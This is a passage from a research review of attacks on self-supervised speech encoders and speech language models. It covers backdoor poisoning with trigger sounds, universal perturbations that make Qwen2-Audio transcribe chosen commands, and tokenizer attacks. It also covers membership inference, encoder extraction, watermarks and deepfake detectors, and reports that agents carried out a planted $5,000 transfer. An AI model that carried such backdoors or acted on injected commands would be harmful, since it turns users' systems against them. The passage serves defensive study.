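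Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues tested this in *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025). They connected WavLM Large to TinyLlama, a small open language model. They trained the encoder's upper 15 layers, the connector, and a set of adapters, which are small blocks of extra weights that adjust a language model while its own weights stay fixed. To plant a backdoor, they added a typewriter click to some of the training recordings and replaced the correct answers with one they chose. The success rate of this targeted attack is the share of recordings with the click that produce the attacker's answer.

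When all three parts learned from the poisoned data, the attack succeeded 99% of the time both for transcription and for emotion recognition on CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech. Transcription was harder to attack because the click had to last for the whole recording. The attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time with HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper as the encoder. Whisper is the only one of the four encoders that isn't self-supervised, so whether a pipeline can learn a backdoor doesn't seem to depend on self-supervised pretraining.

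### Poisoning one part at a time

Fortier and colleagues then froze, trained or poisoned each part separately. In the last three rows of the table, they took one part from the fully poisoned pipeline, froze it and trained the others on clean data.

| Parts trained on poisoned data | The other parts | Success, transcription | Success, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Connector and adapters | Clean and frozen | 91.0% | 93.1% |
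| Encoder and adapters | Clean and frozen | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Encoder and connector | Clean and frozen | 97.2% | 100% |
| Encoder only | Clean and frozen | 95.9% | 100% |
| Connector only | Clean and frozen | 59.0% | 95.9% |
| Adapters only | Clean and frozen | 0% | 49.6% |
| Encoder, reused | Trained on clean data | 0% | 99.9% |
| Connector, reused | Trained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
| Adapters, reused | Trained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

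A pipeline without a backdoor predicts the attacker's target emotion by mistake about 14% of the time, so the last two emotion results show almost no effect.

In the second row, a clean, frozen encoder did not protect a pipeline whose other parts were trained on poisoned data. WavLM represents a typewriter click as it does any other sound, and the connector and adapters can learn to respond to it. A developer who downloads the original checkpoint can therefore still be exposed to this attack.

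Another version of the work, titled *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, reports the same main transcription figures but different ones for emotion. It gives 90.1% instead of the table's 100% for poisoning only the encoder, 91% instead of 93.1% with a clean encoder, and 63.5% instead of 99.9% for the reused encoder. In both versions, an emotion backdoor can survive in a reused encoder, but at 63.5% an attacker couldn't rely on it. The emotion results are also noisy, with accuracy on clean recordings ranging from 46% to 71% across these experiments, compared with 61% for an unpoisoned pipeline.

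### Why the transcription backdoor disappeared

Let e be the encoder, g everything after it, and s the trigger. A targeted backdoor needs

g(e(x + s)) = ŷ

where ŷ is the attacker's sentence. This depends on both e and g. In the fully poisoned pipeline, the encoder only had to mark the clicking recordings in some way that the later parts could learn to recognise. It had no need to remove the spoken words from its features. If a developer then trains a new g on clean recordings, nothing teaches it to associate the mark with ŷ, and it can transcribe the words as usual.

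FAB, the attack by Yun and colleagues, removes the spoken words from the features, so it doesn't depend on g in this way. But the attacker can't choose the output.

That choice can be valuable when other software acts on the transcript. Krčo and colleagues backdoored speech models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript, and language-model agents carried out the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

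Emotion recognition probably falls between these cases because it has so few possible answers. An encoder can make triggered speech resemble speech with a chosen emotion, such as anger. Any new g that learns to recognise anger from clean recordings will then label the triggered speech as angry, as the attacker intended. BadEncoder similarly relied on classifiers recognising a picture of a truck. To imitate a whole sentence, the encoder would have to produce the right features for every word in the right order.

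A targeted attacker may be able to do better than the 0% for transcription. The reused encoder had learned the backdoor together with its connector and language model. When Fortier and colleagues poisoned only the encoder, a clean connector and language model produced the attacker's sentence 95.9% of the time. That encoder's features may therefore resemble those of real speech containing the sentence, so a newly trained pipeline might also transcribe it. The table has no results for reusing that encoder. The 0% also counts only appearances of the attacker's sentence, so it does not measure how accurately recordings containing clicks were transcribed.

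### Fine-tuning the reused encoder

For emotion recognition, where the backdoor had survived, Fortier and colleagues unfroze the reused encoder and trained it further on clean recordings, either from CREMA-D again or from IEMOCAP, a different collection of emotional speech.

| Clean data used | Encoder layers updated | Success on CREMA-D | Success on IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9% | 43.6% |
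| CREMA-D | Top 15 | 95.4% | 15.4% |
| CREMA-D | All | 19.1% | 11.5% |
| IEMOCAP | Top 15 | 16.1% | 11.4% |
| IEMOCAP | All | 20.6% | 13.9% |

In the second row, the backdoor survived fine-tuning on CREMA-D even though this updated all of the top 15 layers, the only ones the poisoning had changed. Updating the lower layers as well removed the backdoor, perhaps because this changed the features that the upper layers used to detect the click. A developer who freezes the lower layers, as is common, could therefore keep a backdoor that full fine-tuning would remove.

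Training on IEMOCAP removed the backdoor in both cases. The resulting pipelines identified only 21 to 23% of the emotions in CREMA-D, so the attack's low success rates on that collection may partly reflect poor emotion recognition in general. On IEMOCAP, their accuracy was 45% and 57%, close to the 49% of a system trained on it from the start. The IEMOCAP result is reassuring, and it would matter most to a company that fine-tunes on its own recordings.

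### Poisoned recordings that don't stand apart

Some defences try to remove poisoned recordings from the training data. They compute a model's internal vectors for the recordings and look for a small group that lies apart from the rest, assuming that recordings with the trigger will cluster together. Fortier and colleagues found that poisoned recordings were not directly separable from clean ones in the vectors that their pipeline shares between tasks, so such a filter could miss them.

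The vectors must still contain some sign of the click, because the language model responds differently when the click is present. Someone who knew the trigger could probably train a classifier to detect it, but a defender usually doesn't know it and so has no labelled examples to train on. The finding counts against filters that look for unexplained clusters, but not against every detector.

### Emotion recognisers trained on poisoned data

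An attacker may be able to slip recordings into a training set without modifying the encoder file. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, compared how readily four self-supervised base models learn a backdoor this way: WavLM, wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and Microsoft's UniSpeech-SAT. The trigger was a short, quiet piece of synthetic speech near the end of a recording, and the attacker relabelled each altered recording "angry". The table gives the attack's success rate after poisoning 60% of the training recordings.

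| Dataset | Emotions | data2vec | UniSpeech-SAT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD (Arabic) | 3 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| CaFE (French) | 7 | 74.1% | 87.9% | 75.9% | 62.1% |
| CASIA (Mandarin) | 6 | 45.8% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 37.5% |
| JL Corpus (English) | 10 | 88.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% | 66.0% |

WavLM was the least affected on all four datasets. If the encoders were equally vulnerable and the rankings random, the chance of the same encoder being least affected every time would be 4 × (1/4)⁴, or about 1.6%, so the difference is probably real. Its cause isn't clear. Mixing other voices into the training audio may be part of it, because WavLM was pretrained to disregard short pieces of other voices and the trigger was one such piece. But the mixing can't be the whole explanation, because UniSpeech-SAT's training audio also had other voices mixed in, and the attack's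 average success rate was highest against that encoder.

These figures overstate the attack's effect because Huang and colleagues count every test recording classified as "angry" as a success, including those that really are angry. If CASIA's six emotions are equally common, a sixth of its recordings could count as successes without any backdoor. WavLM's 37.5% would then mean that the trigger changed the predicted emotion to "angry" for only about a quarter of the other recordings.

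Poisoning 60% of the data would also be easy to notice by counting labels. With six equally common emotions, the share of recordings labelled "angry" would rise from 17% to 67%. But on the JL Corpus, the attack on wav2vec 2.0 succeeded more than 80% of the time once about 40% of the recordings were poisoned. Accuracy on clean speech fell from 87.0% to 84.6% when averaged over poisoning levels up to 60%, though data2vec lost almost ten points on the JL Corpus.

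Huang and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are particularly susceptible to such triggers, but their experiment can't show this because it included no other kind of encoder. They also trained each of the four encoders separately on poisoned data, so the results show that the same method works on all of them, not that a backdoor passes from one to another.

### One added sound for any recording

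An attacker who can't poison anything may still be able to control a language model's output by altering its input audio. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) assumed an attacker who can compute gradients on a product's encoder but has no access to the language model, its instructions or its safety training. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba that uses a Whisper encoder. Whisper isn't self-supervised, so the results apply to systems built on HuBERT or WavLM only by analogy.

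For each of three sentences, they made one waveform that an attacker can add to any recording. It moves the encoder's features towards those of a synthetic voice speaking the sentence. They made the waveforms using audiobooks, then tested each on 1,000 recordings from each of three other datasets. The table gives the share of transcripts that matched the attacker's sentence exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted spellings such as "quinn".

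| Attacker's sentence | Telephone-style speech | Audiobooks | One-second keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey Qwen | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% |
| Unlock the door | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| I will delete your data | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% |

Random noise within the same limit never produced any of the sentences. Wu and colleagues also attacked through the encoder alone, but they needed a new perturbation for every recording and didn't choose the output. Here the attacker makes one perturbation per sentence and can reuse it on speakers and accents that weren't used to make it.

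If the altered features closely match those of the spoken sentence, the language model can't distinguish the attack from a real command. Safety training could still make the model refuse a harmful request, but it couldn't make the model detect that nobody made the request. Ziv and colleagues therefore recommend defences at the encoder.

Ziv and colleagues tested only transcription, so their results do not show whether an assistant would act on a transcript such as "unlock the door". They call the added sound subtle but support this with a spectrogram, not a listening test, so it is unclear how noticeable the sound was. Each sample of it could reach 2% of the maximum amplitude. For speech with an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 10% of the maximum, this guarantees an SNR of only 14 dB, compared with 20 to 30 dB in many of the attacks described earlier. They worked with digital files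 and one language model. They also assumed that the attacker has the product's exact encoder, so a product whose encoder had been trained further might be harder to attack.

### Attacks on speech tokenizers

Many speech language models receive speech as tokens from a speech tokenizer, which is usually an encoder followed by a quantiser. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the recording and several public encoders but no access to the target product. The attack used ordinary acoustic measurements and three surrogate models: HuBERT, the Whisper encoder and S3Tokenizer, which learned its tokens from labelled speech. Only HuBERT is self-supervised, so the results don't show how much the attack depends on self-supervised features. The method takes about 22 seconds of computing for each second of audio, so it suits files prepared in advance rather than live speech.

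The attack on ordinary recognisers also worked on audio language models. Their average WER was 58% across 11 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen2-Audio's WER rose from 3% to 97% on one English dataset, but this is weak evidence of transfer because Qwen2-Audio uses a Whisper encoder and one of the surrogates was also a Whisper encoder. The 81% WER of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose weights are private, on a Chinese dataset is stronger evidence.

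Answers to questions about recordings degraded less. Zhang and colleagues asked each of four models 100 questions and used another language model to grade the answers. The average grade fell from 7.6 to 5.5, and each model lost between 1.9 and 2.5 points. A model may still be able to answer a question when it has misinterpreted part of the recording.

Listeners could hear the added sound. Twenty volunteers rated the altered audio 3.0 out of 5 for quality and 4.3 for preserving the words. Zhang and colleagues compare the added sound to background noise in a café and don't claim that it is imperceptible. Of the existing defences they tried, a diffusion purifier worked best, lowering one recogniser's WER from 104% to 22%.

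The attack changed 99.9% of S3Tokenizer's tokens. Gaussian noise of equal energy changed 56%, but a HuBERT recogniser had a WER of only 9.8% with the same noise. A changed token therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lost word, since two tokens can represent nearly the same sound.

### A hardened tokenizer

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues designed their hardened tokenizer, ROSETok, to keep its features stable rather than its tokens. They trained its encoder on noisy speech to match the features that a frozen Whisper encoder computes from the clean version. They then trained it briefly on 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack. To compare tokenizers, they fed the features from before the quantiser to a small language model that had learned the task from clean speech only, and tested it on spoken commands. Higher scores are better.

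| Tokenizer | Clean | Gaussian noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, before training on attacks | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, after training on attacks | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken withstands noise, as it was designed to, but it still loses most of its score under attack. ROSETok loses much less. It scored 62.4 even before training on any attacked recordings, so training on random noise with a steady target accounts for a good part of the improvement.

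The main weakness of this test is that the attacker used other encoders, not ROSETok, as surrogates. The final version of ROSETok had also trained on the kind of perturbation used in the test. An attacker with ROSETok's weights could look for sounds that change its features. ROSETok might then lose much of its protection, as the recognisers defended by Nafez and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues say that ROSETok isn't a complete defence.

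The choice of Whisper as the model to imitate also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues used HuBERT instead, the tokenizer reconstructed speech just as well, but its score on spoken commands, measured with a simple classifier, fell from 73.9 to 31.5. The method may therefore work less well for a developer who wants to keep HuBERT's features and make them harder to attack. There is better evidence for doing this with the further training that Mousavi and colleagues applied to self-supervised encoders.

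## What an encoder's outputs reveal about its training data and its weights

A company can keep its encoder on a server and send customers only the feature vectors. An attacker who sees only these vectors can't compute gradients or alter weights, but may still be able to infer whose speech was in the training data. With enough vectors, an attacker can also train a copy of the encoder. The evidence for copying is much stronger than the evidence that outputs expose the training data.

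### Scoring a recording or a speaker

Tseng, Kao and Lee (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models*, ran what they describe as the first membership inference attack on self-supervised speech encoders. Their attacker sends in recordings, receives vectors, and knows nothing about the network's design or its pretraining task. Without the pretraining loss, the attacker needs some other number that differs between members and non-members. For a single recording with frame vectors h₁, h₂ and so on, they used

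S_recording = the average of [1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)] over all pairs of frames

and guessed "member" if the score was high. One second of sound has 49 frames and so 1,176 pairs. To decide whether a speaker was in the data, they averaged the frames of each of the speaker's recordings into one vector H̄ and compared those:

S_speaker = the average of cos(H̄ᵢ, H̄ⱼ) over all pairs of recordings

Pretraining pulls some vectors together and pushes others apart, so the vectors for sounds the network trained on should be arranged differently from those for new sounds. This is plausible, but the reasoning doesn't prove it.

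An improved version replaces the formula with a small neural network. The attacker has no confirmed members to train it on, so they take a pool of non-members and train the network with the 500 highest-scoring recordings labeled "member" and the 500 lowest-scoring labeled "non-member". The speaker-level attack uses one speaker with each label.

Tseng and colleagues tested HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and two other self-supervised encoders, CPC and TERA. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows results for the improved attack on single recordings, with non-members from two collections.

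| Encoder | Non-members from LibriSpeech | Non-members from VCTK |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.936 | 0.938 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.925 | 0.912 |
| TERA | 0.920 | 0.876 |
| CPC | 0.827 | 0.938 |

For speakers, the AUC was at least 0.997 in all eight cases. Taken at face value, this result means that anyone who can query the encoder could tell almost without error whether a given person's voice was in the training data.

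### Members and non-members from different recordings

The members came from one training portion of LibriSpeech, and the non-members came from LibriSpeech's development and test portions or from VCTK, a separate collection. The members were all "clean" recordings, but half of the development and test portions are the harder "other" recordings. The two groups therefore differ in more than membership, and such differences can affect the score. For example, a recording with long pauses contains many nearly identical frames, so it tends to score low whether or not the encoder trained on it.

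Drawing non-members from a different collection makes this problem worse, although Tseng and colleagues took the similar results with VCTK as a sign that the choice didn't matter.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, measured the size of the problem by training simple classifiers to separate the official training and test portions of eight datasets without running any audio model. (Lee is an author of both papers.) On LibriSpeech, a classifier using only acoustic measurements such as pitch, energy and frequency balance had an AUC of 0.998. Another, using only recording length, file size, and word and character counts, had an AUC of 1.

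They then attacked two audio language models whose training data is public. On LibriSpeech, the attack on one of them, Audio Flamingo 3, had an AUC of 0.938, and its scores correlated at 0.78 with those of the model-free acoustic classifier. On SPGISpeech, where the acoustic classifier had an AUC of only 0.52, the attacks had AUCs of 0.519 and 0.507. They also got an AUC of 1 when they compared training recordings from two different datasets, even though every recording was a member.

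This means the LibriSpeech test can't separate the effects of memorisation from those of recording conditions. The HuBERT result isn't necessarily an artefact, though, because Dong and colleagues studied different models and trained their classifiers on correctly labelled examples, which the earlier attack didn't have.

Two of the earlier paper's own results point towards recording conditions. One is an attempt at a defence, in which Tseng and colleagues played the recordings backwards. HuBERT never heard reversed speech in pretraining, so an attack that relied on memory of particular recordings should have got weaker. The AUC went from 0.936 to 0.932, and for wav2vec 2.0 it rose slightly. They concluded that reversal is a poor defence. But reversing a recording leaves its length, background noise and frequency balance unchanged, so the result is also what one would expect if the attack was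 detecting those. (A memory of the speaker's voice might survive reversal too.)

The other is the speaker attack on TERA, where the plain similarity score had an AUC of only 0.60. A network trained on two people selected using that score reached an AUC of 0.9995, though neither person was in the pretraining data. It is hard to see how the network could have learned to recognize membership from two non-members.

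The text of the recordings can also be a confounding factor. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) tried to verify LibriSpeech speakers from the sequence of speech sounds alone, without voice or timing information, and got an equal error rate of 30.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Recordings by the same LibriSpeech reader may therefore resemble each other partly because of what the person is reading.

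The paper's comparisons between models are even less reliable. It reports that larger models leak less, but it gives the same pair of results (0.6672 for recordings and 0.9300 for speakers) for a wav2vec 2.0 trained on 960 hours and for one trained on 60,000 hours. The paper's 2021 version also says that more pretraining data lowered the speaker-level AUC, which fits the numbers, but its conference version says that less data did.

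A simple way to test the score properly is to split the speakers of a single collection at random, pretrain one encoder on each half, and check whether the score favours each encoder's own half. If an encoder trained on neither half still separates them, the score reflects differences between the recordings, not whether they were used in training. Until someone does this for HuBERT or WavLM, the near-perfect figures shouldn't be cited as evidence of a leak.

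### Names recovered from pretraining audio

An attack that needs the weights provides better evidence that self-supervised encoders can memorise some of their pretraining data. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) pretrained a 600-million-parameter encoder on Libri-Light audiobooks using BEST-RQ, a method that gets its target codes from a random projection instead of HuBERT's clustering. They fine-tuned it for transcription on speech from which they had removed every passage with a name after "Mister", "Miss" or "Misses". Then they took recordings from the pretraining data, replaced the name with noise such as café chatter, and examined what the recogniser transcribed in its place.

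The fine-tuned model produced the correct name for about 1.5% of roughly 1,000 recordings. Since the encoder was pretrained without transcripts and the fine-tuning data contained no such names, the model must have produced the correct names either from the pretraining audio or by chance.

The recogniser never produced the right name on about 80 test recordings, but that comparison is weak because a success rate of 1.5% would yield no correct name in 80 attempts about 30% of the time. One of the defences provides a more convincing control. Jagielski and colleagues removed the recordings with such names from the pretraining audio and repeated the attack. The recogniser still filled the gap with some name about as often as before (10 to 12% of the time, compared with 11 to 14%), but with the right one at most 0.3% of the time. This suggests that its earlier correct answers depended on the removed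 recordings.

A 1.5% success rate is of little use to an attacker. Using silence instead of noise and discarding outputs that left the gap empty could raise the share of correct answers among the rest to only about 8%. Adding noise and short silences during pretraining cut the success rate to between 0.1 and 0.3% without raising the word error rate. Removing frequently repeated phrases did little, because most names weren't repeated often enough to be removed.

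### Letting speakers check whether their recordings were used

Membership inference could also give evidence to speakers who suspect that a company trained on their calls without consent. *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* (Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues, 2024) tested this for ordinary speech recognisers, not self-supervised encoders.

The auditor first trains their own recogniser, called a shadow model, so they know exactly which recordings it learned from. They then train a classifier on how the shadow model responds to members and non-members, and apply that classifier to the company's recogniser. In the test on single recordings, members and non-members came from the same speakers, which removes much of the problem in the HuBERT experiment.

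Using only transcripts and confidence scores, the audit was right about 70% of the time for single recordings. Access to the raw outputs, from which the auditor can compute the training loss, raised this to 87%. Adding random and adversarial noise to the recording and measuring how the loss changed raised it by about one more percentage point. The table shows the full method with three kinds of shadow model. "Found" means the share of true members the method identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

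| Shadow model | Recordings, accuracy | Recordings found | Speakers, accuracy | Speakers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own model | 88.1% | 17.9% | 78.1% | 14.9% |
| Same design, other data | 86.6% | 12.8% | 79.7% | 7.9% |
| Different design | 69.8% | 6.0% | 61.8% | 5.7% |

Teixeira and colleagues include the first row's shadow model as an upper bound, since no real auditor would have it. At the second row's rates, if 1,000 people asked for an audit and half of them were in the data, the audit would correctly identify about 40 of those 500 and wrongly name 5 others. A positive result would then be good evidence that someone was in the data, but a negative result would be almost no evidence that they weren't. If only 10 of the 1,000 were in the data, the audit would probably identify at most one of them, along with about 10 false alarms.

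Applying the method to HuBERT would require some cooperation from the company, because computing the pretraining loss requires the projection matrix and codebook, which published checkpoints often lack. The recogniser in this test was also trained on the same 300 hours of speech 60 times over, which gives a network plenty of opportunity to memorise.

An attack's average accuracy can hide the speakers who are most exposed. *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automation Speech Recognition Models* (Shah et al., 2021) found that strong regularisation, which discourages a recogniser from fitting its training data too closely, cut the attack's overall accuracy to 52%. But for a quarter of the speakers, more than 75% of its "member" guesses were right. If each speaker had only a few recordings, some would pass 75% by chance.

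If an audit succeeds, the speaker will probably want the data's influence removed. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) proposes a way to do this for a HuBERT Base fine-tuned for transcription. The method finds the centres of a speaker's vector clusters and trains the network to scatter the vectors away from them while still transcribing well. This makes the speaker harder to recognise in the features, but that isn't quite the same as undoing the training.

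### Rebuilding speech from stored vectors

The vectors also reveal a lot about the input recording, even if the encoder has memorised nothing. A company might store encoder features instead of call recordings, believing that this protects the callers.

WavLM's features can reveal what a speaker said. When Liao and colleagues left out the part of their attack meant to cause errors, their vocoder turned WavLM Large features back into speech that Whisper-small transcribed almost as well as the original recordings. Encoder features also preserve information about the speaker's voice, as shown by the accuracy of speaker recognition systems built on frozen encoders.

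The problem extends to models that use speech representations internally. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) verified speakers from the representations inside Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model, with an equal error rate of 6.4%. Adding a protective step raised this to 36.9%.

How much a set of vectors reveals depends on how finely it divides the recording. In *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) trained the same kind of generator to rebuild five-second music clips from the outputs of several encoders. They checked how often a rebuilt clip was closer to its original than to any of the other 26,366 clips in the test.

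| What the generator received | Own original ranked first |
|---|---|
| CLAP, one vector for the whole clip | 0.6% |
| CLAP, one vector per second | 2.4% |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequency | 9.4% |
| ConvNeXt, not averaged | 35.2% |
| EnCodec, 150 vectors per second | 89.4% |

Even the single vector does some 150 times better than chance, which is about 0.004%. EnCodec's lead is partly due to its training to reconstruct audio, but the comparisons within CLAP and within ConvNeXt change only the level of detail, not the encoder. The test didn't include speech or any encoder like HuBERT. If the pattern holds for speech encoders, a company that needs only one label per recording would expose less by storing a single averaged vector than by storing 50 a second. The average would hide most of the wording, but it would still help to identify the speaker.

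A developer could measure how much their own system leaks before deciding what to store. *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026), which is about sensors that count people in buildings, describes a suitable test. It trains one network to identify the speaker from the stored vectors and another to rebuild the audio, then runs the rebuilt audio through Whisper and counts how many of the original words are recovered. The test uses only speakers absent from the encoder's training data.

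### Training a copy from the answers

In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the encoder itself. In *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to extract HuBERT Base and WavLM Base+, which they describe as the first such attempt on a large speech model.

Their copy has the usual seven convolutional layers but only two Transformer layers, against twelve in the original. They first pretrained it on 960 hours of audiobooks with HuBERT's own method. Then they sent recordings to the victim, collected the outputs of its fourth, eighth and twelfth layers, and attached three small prediction heads to the copy, one for each layer. If h is the victim's vector at some frame and layer, and ĥ the copy's prediction of it, each with D numbers, the loss is

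−log σ(cos(h, ĥ)) + (1/D) × ‖h − ĥ‖₁

summed over frames and layers, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The first term rewards a vector that points in the right direction and the second makes the individual numbers match. Using three layers should give the copy both the voice information of the lower layers and the word information of the upper ones.

Queries cost money, so the attacker wants to choose them well. Hsu, Li and colleagues compared choosing clips at random with several other methods. One picks the clips on which the copy has the highest pretraining loss, on the theory that it will learn most from them. Another converts each clip into cluster numbers and compares clips by the triples of consecutive numbers they contain. If two clips contain 100 different triples between them and share 20, their distance is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. The method repeatedly adds the clip furthest from those already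 chosen. A third picks clips with varied transcripts.

The table gives results for WavLM Base+ with clips chosen by loss. As in SUPERB, the copy stays frozen and a small head learns each task. Lower scores are better for diarization, and higher scores are better for the other tasks.

| | Keyword spotting | Intent | Emotion | Diarization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy before any queries | 92.4% | 77.9% | 57.7% | 7.9% |
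| 6 minutes of queries | 93.7% | 82.9% | 59.9% | 9.0% |
| 1 hour | 94.7% | 90.1% | 61.8% | 7.7% |
| 10 hours | 95.5% | 92.3% | 63.7% | 7.2% |
| Unlimited queries | 96.3% | 95.7% | 64.0% | 6.7% |
| WavLM Base+ itself | 97.4% | 99.0% | 68.7% | 3.5% |

Ten hours of queries closed 55% to 68% of the gap to the original on the first three tasks. On diarization they closed only 14%, and six minutes of queries made the copy worse. The copy mostly failed to acquire WavLM's ability to follow one voice among several, which was the main thing WavLM's pretraining added. Choosing clips with as many different speakers as possible didn't fix this. Even unlimited queries left a gap on every task, perhaps because two Transformer layers can't match twelve.

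The attacker can skip the pretraining. A small network that started from random weights and trained on the target encoder's outputs for ten hours of randomly chosen queries did better on all four tasks than the same network with 960 hours of pretraining and no queries. It scored 86.5% on intent classification.

How the queries were selected mattered less. With one hour of query audio, selecting by loss rather than at random added 2.3 points on intent classification but only 0.2 on emotion recognition, and made diarization slightly worse. Selecting by loss had no clear benefit when the queries came from other collections, including one in Mandarin.

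All of this assumes a service that returns the outputs of several layers separately. A service that returns only the last layer's output, or a transcript, would give the attacker much less information, but Hsu, Li and colleagues didn't test either case.

### Which encoders are worth copying

HuBERT Base and WavLM Base+, which anyone can download, stood in for encoders that companies keep private.

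Some private encoders are fine-tuned versions of public ones. An attacker copying one of these could start from the public checkpoint instead of a two-layer network, and would probably get a better copy with fewer queries. An attacker who only wants to cause transcription errors may not need to extract the encoder, because Nafez and colleagues seriously degraded private recognisers using only the public original. Extraction threatens companies that pretrained from scratch on their own recordings most, because their weights are secret and perturbations made on another encoder tend to work less well against theirs.

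A copy could change that by serving as a surrogate. Hsu, Li and colleagues didn't try this. Good scores on SUPERB don't guarantee that it would work, because the copy learned to match the victim on ordinary speech and may respond quite differently to a perturbation. An attacker could include perturbed recordings among the queries so that the copy also learns how the victim responds to them.

### Defences tested on image encoders

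Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, examined five defences and judged all of them inadequate for self-supervised encoders. In their experiments on image encoders, they used 200,000 queries to copy one that had been trained on 1.2 million images. The copy scored 90.5% on a clothing-recognition task, compared with 91.9% for the original.

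They attribute the difficulty partly to the fact that several defences rely on labels, which an encoder doesn't produce. An encoder's output also contains far more information than a classifier's (2,048 numbers for the main encoder they attacked), so each query is more useful for training a copy.

A service can distort the vectors it returns to hinder extraction, but this also harms paying customers who train their own systems on them. A prepared attacker may also be able to undo the distortion. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) considered services that round the numbers, keep only the largest ones, or add misleading noise. Their attacker applies each defence to their own encoders, then trains one network to recognise which defence is in use and another to undo it. The first network identified the defence more than 99% of the time, and the second raised the accuracy of existing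 extraction attacks by up to 24.6%. These experiments, too, were on images.

A service could instead watch for suspicious customers. Ren and colleagues describe a defence that relies on thieves' queries producing vectors spread over much more of the feature space than a normal customer's. In speech, this should catch thieves who pick clips as unlike each other as possible. However, picking clips at random worked nearly as well for stealing an encoder, and a call centre with customers in forty countries might look just as suspicious as a thief.

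Other defences make theft slower or easier to prove, rather than preventing it. One makes each customer's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer, with harder puzzles for unusual behaviour, so copying takes more computation.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden behaviour that lets an owner recognise a stolen encoder. *SSL-WM* (2022) trains the encoder to produce nearly the same vector for every input that carries a secret pattern. A classifier built on the stolen encoder will then tend to give all such inputs the same label, whatever its task, and the owner can test for this with ordinary queries. Suppose a keyword spotter normally spreads 100 varied recordings over its 12 answers. If adding the pattern makes it give nearly all of them the same answer, it probably contains the watermarked encoder.

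This is the same mechanism as the backdoor that Yun and colleagues planted in HuBERT, used by the owner instead of an attacker. It carries the same risk, since anyone who learns the pattern can disable every product built on the encoder. It also suits some tasks less well than others, because a recogniser that outputs whole sentences has no single label for the owner to look for.

If the thief sells feature vectors directly, the owner does not need the classifier. *ArmSSL* (2026) sends the suspect service pairs of inputs, one clean and one watermarked, and applies a statistical test to the cosine similarity of each pair's feature vectors.

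Watermarks were designed for copied files and are less likely to survive extraction. The extracted copy learns only from the thief's queries, so if none of them contains the secret pattern, nothing directly teaches the copy to respond to it. *StegGuard* (2023), which identifies image encoders from a message hidden in their outputs, credits earlier researchers with making watermarks more resistant to extraction, but Ren and colleagues still regard it as a serious threat to them.

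The closest test on speech used VGGVox, a network trained on labelled recordings to identify speakers. *Free Fine-tuning* (2022) reports that its watermark confirmed ownership on more than 92% of the verification samples, compared with none for the unmarked model, and that speaker identification accuracy stayed at 84.2%. VGGVox isn't self-supervised and outputs a speaker's name, so the result is weak evidence about a private HuBERT whose owner sells feature vectors. Such an owner's most dependable protection is probably to return only what the customer needs, which means a transcript or label if that is enough, and otherwise features from one layer instead of all twelve.

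## Deepfake-speech detectors built on shared encoders

Banks and call centres can use deepfake-speech detectors to tell callers' real voices from synthetic ones. Many are built on the same public encoders as the systems they protect. If a bank uses WavLM both to recognise customers and to detect synthetic voices, a single flaw in WavLM could weaken both. Yun and colleagues didn't test their siren backdoor on a detector, but one that took its features from the affected layers would receive the same constant vector as the systems they tested.

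### From feature vectors to a verdict

In the simplest design, the detector averages the encoder's T vectors over time and applies a linear classifier:

s = w · (1/T) Σ hₜ + b

The detector labels the recording fake if the score s passes a threshold. It learns w and b from recordings labelled real or fake. Many detectors also fine-tune the encoder, or replace the averaging with a larger network such as AASIST, which relates features across time and frequency. The usual measure is again the equal error rate (EER), with fakes in place of impostors.

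Older detectors used hand-designed spectral features, similar to filterbanks, and had to learn what real speech is like from their labelled recordings alone. The most common training collection, ASVspoof 2019, comes from a series of public detection challenges and has only 2,580 real recordings in its training set. A detector built on a shared encoder starts with a model that has already learned from at least hundreds of hours of real speech.

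Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, tested how far this knowledge goes by building a detector without any fakes. They computed the mean μ and covariance Σ of frozen WavLM Base+ features for the 2,580 real recordings. They then scored each new recording, with averaged features z, by its distance from them:

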